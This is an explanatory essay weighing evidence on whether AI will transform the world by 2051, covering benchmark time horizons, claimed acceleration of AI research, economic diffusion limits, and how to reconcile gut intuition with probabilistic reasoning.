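Interest rates might even fall because people expect a transformation. A worker who thinks AI will take her job in ten years has a strong reason to save now, while she still has a wage. If the owners of AI companies receive most of the gains and everyone else is afraid of being left behind, the extra saving could outweigh the upward effect on rates that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe. Their formula treats the whole population as one person who shares in the growth. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can also push rates up, even if investors expect only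 good profits rather than a transformation.

How much investors know is also uncertain. A trader who expects transformative AI in 2035 could sell long-term bonds today, but she might lose money for years before others agreed with her, and she could not collect her profit if AI killed everyone. Investors struggled with a much simpler forecast in early 2020. The S&P 500 share index reached a record on 19 February, when the coronavirus was already spreading in several countries, and lost about a third of its value over the next five weeks.

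## How strong is the direct case that AI will change the world soon?

Base rates leave out most of what AI systems have learned to do. People who expect a transformation within years argue mainly from those abilities, in four steps:

1. AI's capabilities improve along trends that researchers can measure.
2. If the trends continue, AI systems will soon do most of the work of AI research.
3. Once they do, AI improves faster still, which is recursive self-improvement.
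4. The resulting systems transform science and the economy.

Step 1 has the best support, because researchers have tested dozens of models on the same tasks. Step 2 extends results from tasks with clear answers to work that often lacks them, and the latest data conflict. The evidence for step 3 comes from inside two AI companies, and much of it is unpublished or has other possible explanations. Step 4 is the weakest. AI has had no large effect on output or employment so far, and even with very capable systems, it would still take time to build factories, run drug trials and win customers.

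Nobody can calculate exact Bayes factors for the evidence behind these steps, but rough guesses help compare a world where transformative AI arrives by 2051 with one where it arrives later.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR. They timed experts on software and machine-learning tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each system tries every task six times, and that METR then fits a curve to its success rate. In simplified form, the curve is

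chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and b is 0.6, the system completes half of the 10-hour tasks, 80% of the one-hour tasks and 20% of the 100-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is then only a tenth of the 50% horizon. Real systems show gaps of about this size. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

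A 10-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job that takes a person 10 hours. The people METR times are skilled but new to the task, so an employee who knew the project would often be faster. The tasks are also self-contained, and software can score them. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that they had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

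Measurement has become harder as the tasks have grown longer. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Changing the set of tasks had also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the recent pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast by about four months.

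A more basic criticism is that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI has barely more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The longest time horizons rose from about 4 minutes in 2023 to an hour in early 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years came from progress through this easier range.

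Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it compared. The acceleration seems to have begun in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

Rapid progress on such tests is likely if transformative AI is a decade or two away, but it could also happen if it isn't. Chess programs improved for decades until no person could beat them, with little effect on the economy. If progress like this by 2026 had a 60% chance of happening if AI will transform the world by 2051, and a 20% chance otherwise, its Bayes factor would be 3.

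### How much the doubling time matters

Suppose the best AI now has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's task set could measure reliably in May. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it is

16 × 2^(m ÷ d) hours

With a working month of 160 hours and a working year of 2,000, the horizon reaches longer tasks after these times:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | A month's work | A year's work | Ten years' work |
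|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 1.9 years | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 3 years | 1.3-fold | 10 years | 21 years | 31 years |

The rate matters a lot for a five-year forecast. After five years, the faster trend gives a horizon of about 830 working years, while the seven-month trend gives three. The rate matters much less over the next 25 years, because even if horizons doubled only once every three years, AI would reach year-long tasks before 2051. A sceptic therefore has to argue that the trend will nearly stop, or that performance on long test tasks is a poor guide to performance in research.

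The second argument has good grounds. METR (2026) itself calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All the tasks in its original set are self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months requires collaboration. Todd reports a common counterargument that AI which has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also manage it over several months. One of his readers replied that a junior programmer who can finish a two-week job alone is still not ready to plan a project with a million lines of code.

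### Is AI research already speeding up?

For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw unpublished data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

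Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that extra computing power did not explain the acceleration. It credited AI with most of the current speed-up, but thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

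Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

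The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running comment thread. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when companies began training reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's models showed no speedup that year but a very similar one in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at first, but it does not explain why METR, having seen the unpublished data, thinks AI is now the main reason progress remains fast.

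METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because its staff had not expected it. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But one company doubling its pace would not be very surprising even if transformation were decades away, since OpenAI had done it before without much help from AI. A Bayes factor of about 2 seems reasonable for someone who has read only the public version.

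Pretraining loss provides a different sign of acceleration. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The usual relationship between computing power and loss would suggest a slowdown in the rate of decline.

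The drop could still have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had neglected pretraining for two years and then applied two years of improvements at once. OpenAI's data fit that account. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method.

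GPT-5.2 was nevertheless far more capable than GPT-4, because later stages of training had greatly improved. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the related point that pretraining loss does not depend on the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Broader indexes of capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for this gap between loss and capability, that models differ in how well they use longer answers. The loss data are weak evidence, with a Bayes factor only slightly above 1, because a company catching up on neglected work would produce much the same curve.

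### When a speed-up feeds itself

If AI makes research twice as fast and the pace then stays there, ten years of progress will take five. Recursive self-improvement also requires each improvement to raise research output by a larger factor than it raises the difficulty of finding the next one.

Suppose each doubling of AI's ability multiplies research output by m, and the next doubling takes k times as much research as the last. Then

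time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × k ÷ m

If m is 2 and k is 1.5, a doubling that takes 12 months is followed by one that takes 9 and then one that takes less than 7. The pace keeps rising until something else limits it. If k is 2.5, the next doublings take 15 and then 19 months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping more and more. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure because companies have added researchers, computing power and AI assistance at the same time.

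Limited computing power can also keep m low, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the labour then multiplies output by only about 1.4. With k at 1.5, each doubling would take slightly longer than the last unless the company also added chips for experiments.

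Cotra uses this model to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If growth in computing power has not changed, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Squaring that gives a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelvefold.

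This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Todd warned in the spring that software engineers in an earlier METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He thought a 1.6-fold labour gain was more realistic than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported at the time, and calculated that it would make progress only 1.2 times as fast. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Someone who doesn't believe in a tenfold gain can use Cotra's arithmetic to argue that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

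Researchers could not work out k even from a true tenfold gain. To show that the loop sustains itself, they would need to see the pace keep rising after the easy ideas ran out, and one year at a faster pace is too short for that.

### Proofs of famous open problems

AI can now make discoveries that experts had sought for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859, followed in November. That month, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest routes along the edges of many-sided shapes in high dimensions. A computer has checked the local smoothing proof and the Hirsch disproof line by line.

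These results show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. They are also direct evidence for part of step 4, since mathematics is a science and AI is changing it. Their implications for other sciences are less clear, because mathematics suits AI training unusually well. A computer can check an attempted proof within seconds or hours, without a laboratory or a patient. Chess had the same advantage, and machines came to play it well without the general intelligence that many people once thought they would need.

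The general-purpose models that prove theorems also write software and run experiments, so their success in mathematics is stronger evidence about AI's ability to do other work than a chess program's victory was. If transformation were many decades away, it would be rather surprising for AI to solve problems this difficult in 2026. A Bayes factor of about 3 in favor of earlier transformation would account for both this surprise and the special nature of mathematics.

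Multiplying the factors for the time horizons, the acceleration at Anthropic and the proofs gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. That is too high, because improvements in training reasoning models contributed to all three findings. Treated as a single piece of evidence, they would have a factor of about 3, so the combined figure should be between 3 and 18.

### Real research is messier

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from test scores with records of real research work inside OpenAI and Google. It compares time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that AI completes with an 80% success rate. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable AI available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about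 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

Those short horizons are consistent with a more favorable figure from the same OpenAI data. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that AI completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a system can finish almost half of the three-hour tasks and still be unreliable on half-hour ones.

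Part of Naam's gap comes from the extrapolation. The 26.7 hours is a time horizon estimated from scores on a broad index, not one measured by METR. METR's 80% figure in May was 3.1 hours. If that had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by September, roughly 32 times OpenAI's figure.

Naam discusses the objection that real requests can also be vague or impossible. If 15% of requests would fail whoever attempted them, AI would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would look very short. He also considers whether Anthropic is simply well ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and he calls this failure to publish irresponsible.

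A constant gap would only delay the trend. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, which would take two years at the recent pace or four at the older one. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If real work follows a slower trend, the dates based on METR's tests are too early by more than a few years. Four months of data from one company cannot settle the question, but they come from the kind of work that step 2 is about.

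In its November update, METR found a similar weakness in work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

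Companies can train AI on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers automatically. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best.

OpenAI divides research between people and AI in a similar way. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

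This division limits the feedback loop. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, research could go at most five times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. Cotra's tenfold gain would require people to do no more than a tenth of the work. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI can learn to choose good questions and recognise promising results.

One would expect weak judgment and a large gap between tests and real work if transformation were decades away. They are also fairly likely if it is ten years away, since AI could master coding first and judgment later. If their probability is 80% in the slower world and 50% in the faster one, the Bayes factor for the faster world is about 0.6, which offsets only part of the evidence from the trends and the proofs. METR has also only just begun to test judgment on these tasks, so there is no long trend to extrapolate.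 If METR's staff began to use AI-designed evaluations, that would be better evidence for step 2 than another doubling of the time horizon on coding tasks.

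## Why might daily life change slowly even if AI improves quickly?

The direct case for a rapid transformation ends with very capable AI changing science and the economy, and this last step depends on how people use the AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this step will take decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so they don't use the word to mean minor. In his keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan describes AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, so he accepts the size of the change that other researchers expect and disagrees mainly about its speed.

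### Four stages, each with its own limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to a changed society into stages. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the things that slow it down:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Standard tests | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
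| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Studies of how much it helps users | Turning ability into reliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and habits |

Most of the evidence for rapid progress comes from the first stage. AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan remarks that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. A product also has to be reliable. An AI assistant that gets each step of booking a trip right 95% of the time would do well on a test of single steps, but it would complete a ten-step booking without a mistake only about 60% of the time, and few customers would let it use their credit card unsupervised. Developers discover many such faults only after people start using a product,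 so slow adoption also slows improvement. Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades to develop.

Companies can now release a product to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this from diffusion, the spread of a technology into general use. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they published a guide to their essay which reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day. The last stage of diffusion is the hardest to predict because many organisations may have to agree before anything changes. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

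The guide also explains why AI seems to be arriving so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed this feeling to a cognitive bias, then decided that it had a real cause. People who went online in the 1990s had usually spent years hearing about the internet and trying it at work while computers became cheaper. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them, even if they usually don't. Personal experience can therefore exaggerate change as well as hide it, and someone may feel that AI is quickly changing her life when her working day is almost the same as before.

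Narayanan says that his and Kapoor's argument holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and the guide admits that they are more likely to be wrong if that happens. Even then, they expect many obstacles to remain, because designing better AI does not change laws or persuade hospitals to use it.

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated the position and criticised people who stop thinking once they have found an obstacle. For example, one objection to the claim that AI will cure most diseases is that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might work differently. On this view, the speed of change depends partly on political choices, which makes it harder to forecast than a technical trend.

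### How long earlier technologies took

Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electricity took about fifty years to transform American factories and cities. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this example.

The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they reached about half only around 1920. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The big gains came when each machine had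 its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. That often meant a new building, and few owners wanted to pull down a factory that still made money.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) measured delays in the adoption of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. This lag is mainly the time a technology takes to reach a country. By that measure AI has almost no lag, since people in most of the world can use it on a phone. David's factory owners faced a second delay, between being able to buy a technology and reorganising around it. The first delay has shortened, but the second may not have shrunk as much.

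If AI took fifty years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to transform the economy, it would do so by about 2072. Half that time would bring the date forward to about 2047, just within the present generation. The comparison with electricity cannot settle whether AI will transform the economy within a generation, because that depends on how much faster people reorganise now than they did a century ago. The starting date is also uncertain, because AI that can do a scientist's whole job would be a new invention with its own delay, although its users would already have the data centres, the software and some practice.

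The internet is a more recent example of slow economic change. Narayanan points out that most office work now depends on it, which would have sounded crazy in its early days. Yet the change took a few decades, destroyed only some professions and had small effects on productivity. According to Jones, growth in income per person has not risen above its usual 2% a year, even though the computer on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s.

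### Why the slowest task sets the pace

Suppose a lawyer spends four hours of each case on research and four hours with the client. If AI does the research instantly, she can finish two cases in a day instead of one. Her output only doubles, although the machine is infinitely fast. If AI takes over a share f of the time that a job requires, and works k times as fast as the person did, then

output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

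If AI takes over tasks that fill half of a lawyer's time and does them ten times as fast as she does, her output rises 1.8-fold. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise that only to twofold. Automating more of her work would help much more. The speed of AI research likewise depends on how much of it people still have to do.

Economists call tasks like the client meetings weak links, because a chain can be no stronger than its weakest link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole economy. They suppose that machines do one part of the economy's work in unlimited amounts, while the output of every other task stays the same. Then

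output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is that part's share of GDP, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as wheels and frames do in bicycles. If σ is 1, no task is essential, and unlimited amounts of any one of them would make output infinite. Between these extremes, the gains are often surprisingly small:

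| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At that value, automating everything people do at a computer gives an economic gain of about 18%, which would be a huge boom but not an industrial revolution.

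The 18% figure leaves out whatever the displaced office workers do next. Their work accounted for a third of GDP. If they moved into the tasks that made up the other two thirds, and were as productive there as the labour and machinery already in use, they would raise the output of those tasks by half. The total gain would be about 78%. This is too optimistic, because accountants cannot quickly become electricians and would need tools and buildings, but it shows how much the result depends on assuming that other work stays fixed.

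Forecasts for the next decade have been lower still. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI takes over by the average saving on that work. In round numbers close to his, if AI took over 5% of work and made it 15% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.75% over the decade. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year, at least seven times as much. Someone who expects AI to take over most work can accept Acemoglu's method but will reject the 5%, which assumes that AI's abilities stay fairly close to those of 2024.

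Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over a longer period, in a model where automation produces new ideas and new ideas allow more automation. In one version, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are just 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite before 2060, as output does in Roodman's equation. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work.

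These results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a measurement they call "heroic". But the simulations show why intelligent people reach such different conclusions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

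Weak links may delay AI's benefits without delaying its dangers. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging a single link can be very costly, such as when someone uses AI to hack the financial system. The attacker would not have to wait for schools and hospitals to reorganise. Daily life could therefore stay much the same for years and then change suddenly for the worse.

### Could AI remove the obstacles itself?

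AI might do much of the work of adopting AI. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as John Deere, the farm machinery maker, to help them fit its models into their business. If AI could write the connecting software, tidy a customer's records and train its staff, the customer would not have to wait for the engineers. In an ordinary office, this would require neither robots nor new laws. It would help much less with air traffic control, where institutions are the main obstacle.

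New firms can avoid having to reorganise because their founders can plan around AI from the first day, just as someone building a new factory in 1920 could give every machine its own motor. This should work well in software or advertising, where a start-up needs little equipment and no permission. A start-up that builds houses would need capable robots to gain as much. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI giving legal advice, so a start-up offering it may need a change in the law. Even where new firms succeed, competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more and longer arguments, the public gains little from the extra work.

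AI has already spread faster than some earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes figures from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% used personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that computers cost far more, and that most people used AI so rarely in August 2024 that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. oliviahelens prefers to compare AI with smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years. The comparison is fair for AI products used on a screen, which need no robots or changes in law. But those earlier technologies changed how people spend their time without noticeably speeding up economic growth, so they are better evidence that habits can change quickly than that a new industrial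 revolution could happen quickly.

oliviahelens makes a stronger point about what the delay means. Slow adoption reveals something about institutions, and a technology can change the world completely even if it takes a long time. This is right, but it concedes a good deal about timing. oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

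The most ambitious reply is that if AI could do every task, no human bottleneck would remain. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI will acquire the full range of human abilities. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing any job that AI cannot yet do, and train the next model on the recordings. Jones and Tonetti's work partly supports this view, because growth explodes in their model once machines can do everything.

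That reply depends heavily on robots. Jones and Tonetti put labour's share of GDP at about two thirds and treat half of that as cognitive work, so software alone would leave the other half to people. Their examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping an old person with dementia through a confused night. A good enough robot could do the first, but patients' families might still want a person for the second.

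Laws can also slow change, because they can require a human signature long after a machine can do the work without help. Narayanan reports that radiology is projected to grow for decades, and he does not attribute this to any identified ability in which radiologists beat AI. Even without such rules, AI cannot create more land, and some drug trials would still take years.

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles when they use AI in their own research, since they can adopt a new model as soon as they have trained it. AI could therefore speed up AI research long before it changes ordinary workplaces much. But the results of that research would still have to pass through factories, hospitals and governments to transform everyday life.

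### What has changed by late 2026

In the summer, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that consumers and firms were adopting AI rapidly, but that most firms used it little or not at all. The effects on jobs were small and mixed. Productivity growth had picked up recently, but they thought the causes probably predated the spread of generative AI.

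The largest measurable effect so far comes from building AI rather than using it. The economist Jason Furman estimates that Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how much this boom has raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The figure was about 0.6% when he included the accompanying rise in share prices, which made people richer and encouraged them to spend.

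Furman's estimates come from one model, and he deliberately left out any productivity gains from AI. He believes that such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The boom could also reverse without AI getting any worse. He calculates that if data-centre spending and AI share prices fell back, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

Studies disagree about whether AI has reduced young people's employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. France's central bank found that firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations, but it saw no clear fall in the total number of employees. This could be because firms find it easier to leave a post unfilled than to dismiss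 someone. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also finding fewer jobs in occupations that AI hardly affects, so something else must explain at least part of the decline there, and it may be affecting other countries too.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect small effects like these, but such effects are also normal in the early years of a technology that later matters a great deal. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that heavy investment in such technologies typically comes before measurable productivity gains. An economist looking at American factories in 1899 would have seen very little effect from electric motors.

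In Jones and Tonetti's simulations where machines improve at their usual pace, growth eventually explodes if machines come to do everything, and fades if some tasks always need people. Yet the two futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

The faster version is easier to test. It starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate, and exceeds 6% by 2030. Present statistics therefore count against the view that the whole economy is already improving as computers did, but they are much weaker evidence against a transformation that begins in the 2030s or 2040s. If we had a 90% chance of seeing effects this small now given that AI will transform life by 2051, and a 98% chance given that it won't, the Bayes factor for transformation would be about 0.9. Growth still near 2% in the mid-2030s would be much stronger evidence of slow diffusion, especially if AI could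 do most office work by then.

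## What should one believe when the argument persuades but the gut does not?

Someone can go through the evidence, conclude that AI has a one-in-three chance of transforming the world within 25 years, and still expect 2051 to look much like today. She would be astonished if the transformation happened, and none of her plans allow for it. Her gut feeling implies a much lower probability than her reasoning does, and she has to decide which of the two to correct.

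### What a gut feeling is worth

There are good reasons to treat gut doubt as a warning. People often sense that something is wrong with an argument before they can say what, as a house buyer may distrust a seller whose papers are all in order. Someone who says she believes a claim but neither feels nor acts as though it were true should at least ask whether she does believe it. Swindlers and cult recruiters also urge people to ignore their instincts, so anyone who does so deserves extra suspicion.

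How far to trust a feeling depends on the experience behind it. The house buyer has dealt with hundreds of people and has often found out later which of them were honest, but nobody has watched a transformative AI arrive or fail to arrive. The feeling that it won't happen comes largely from having lived through years without such a change, and even fifty of those years are only weak evidence that none is coming.

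Feelings also lag behind knowledge when people know about something only in the abstract. Most recruits leaving for a war would agree that some of their friends will die, yet many are still shocked when it happens. Everyone knows that they will die, but people often start to live differently when a doctor tells them they have months left, although they have learned only roughly when. Their earlier calm was not evidence that they were safe, and neither were normal-looking streets in February 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

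AI has given people many chances to notice their feelings lagging behind their beliefs. Someone could follow language models for years, be sure that machines would one day talk, and still be startled by her first real conversation with one. Because she had already predicted it, the conversation should have taught her a good deal about her feelings but very little about AI. She can avoid repeating the mistake by imagining in detail the next machine she expects, asking how worried or impressed she would be if it were in front of her, and taking that reaction into account now.

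Reactions at close range can mislead too, so it makes sense to adopt an expected future reaction now only if one will know more by then. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem much more likely to her once the plane is on the runway, but she would be silly to raise her estimate today for that reason, since she will have learned nothing about air safety in the meantime. Someone who has spent a month working beside a machine that does a scientist's whole job will have learned a lot.

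### What tomorrow's belief implies about today's

According to probability theory, the probability you give a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities you might give it later, weighted by how likely you are to reach each one. If that average is higher than today's probability, you already expect to raise it, so you should raise it now.

In 2023, GPT-6 was a hypothetical model, two versions beyond the newest one. Suppose that someone then gave an 80% chance that it would be alarmingly capable. If it was, she would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it wasn't, at 10%. Her probability of a catastrophe in 2023 should therefore have been

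0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

A good forecaster may well know the likely direction of her next revision, even though her revisions should average zero. If her estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, it will probably rise, but the expected change is zero. Similarly, someone who is 99% sure that her candidate won yesterday's election expects the morning paper to make her more certain.

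Now suppose she goes by her gut instead. GPT-6 is years away and nothing about it frightens her, so she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% if the model turns out alarmingly capable and 10% if it doesn't. With an 80% chance that it will be alarming, that makes 18% overall. If she would in fact raise that 20% to 50% once she saw such a model, a gambler could profit from her. He asks her to promise that, if GPT-6 is alarming, she will sell him for $30 a ticket that pays $100 after a catastrophe. She agrees, because she thinks the ticket would then be worth $20. When the alarming model arrives, she has to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50. Her beliefs are inconsistent even though nobody could collect on the bet after the worst catastrophes.
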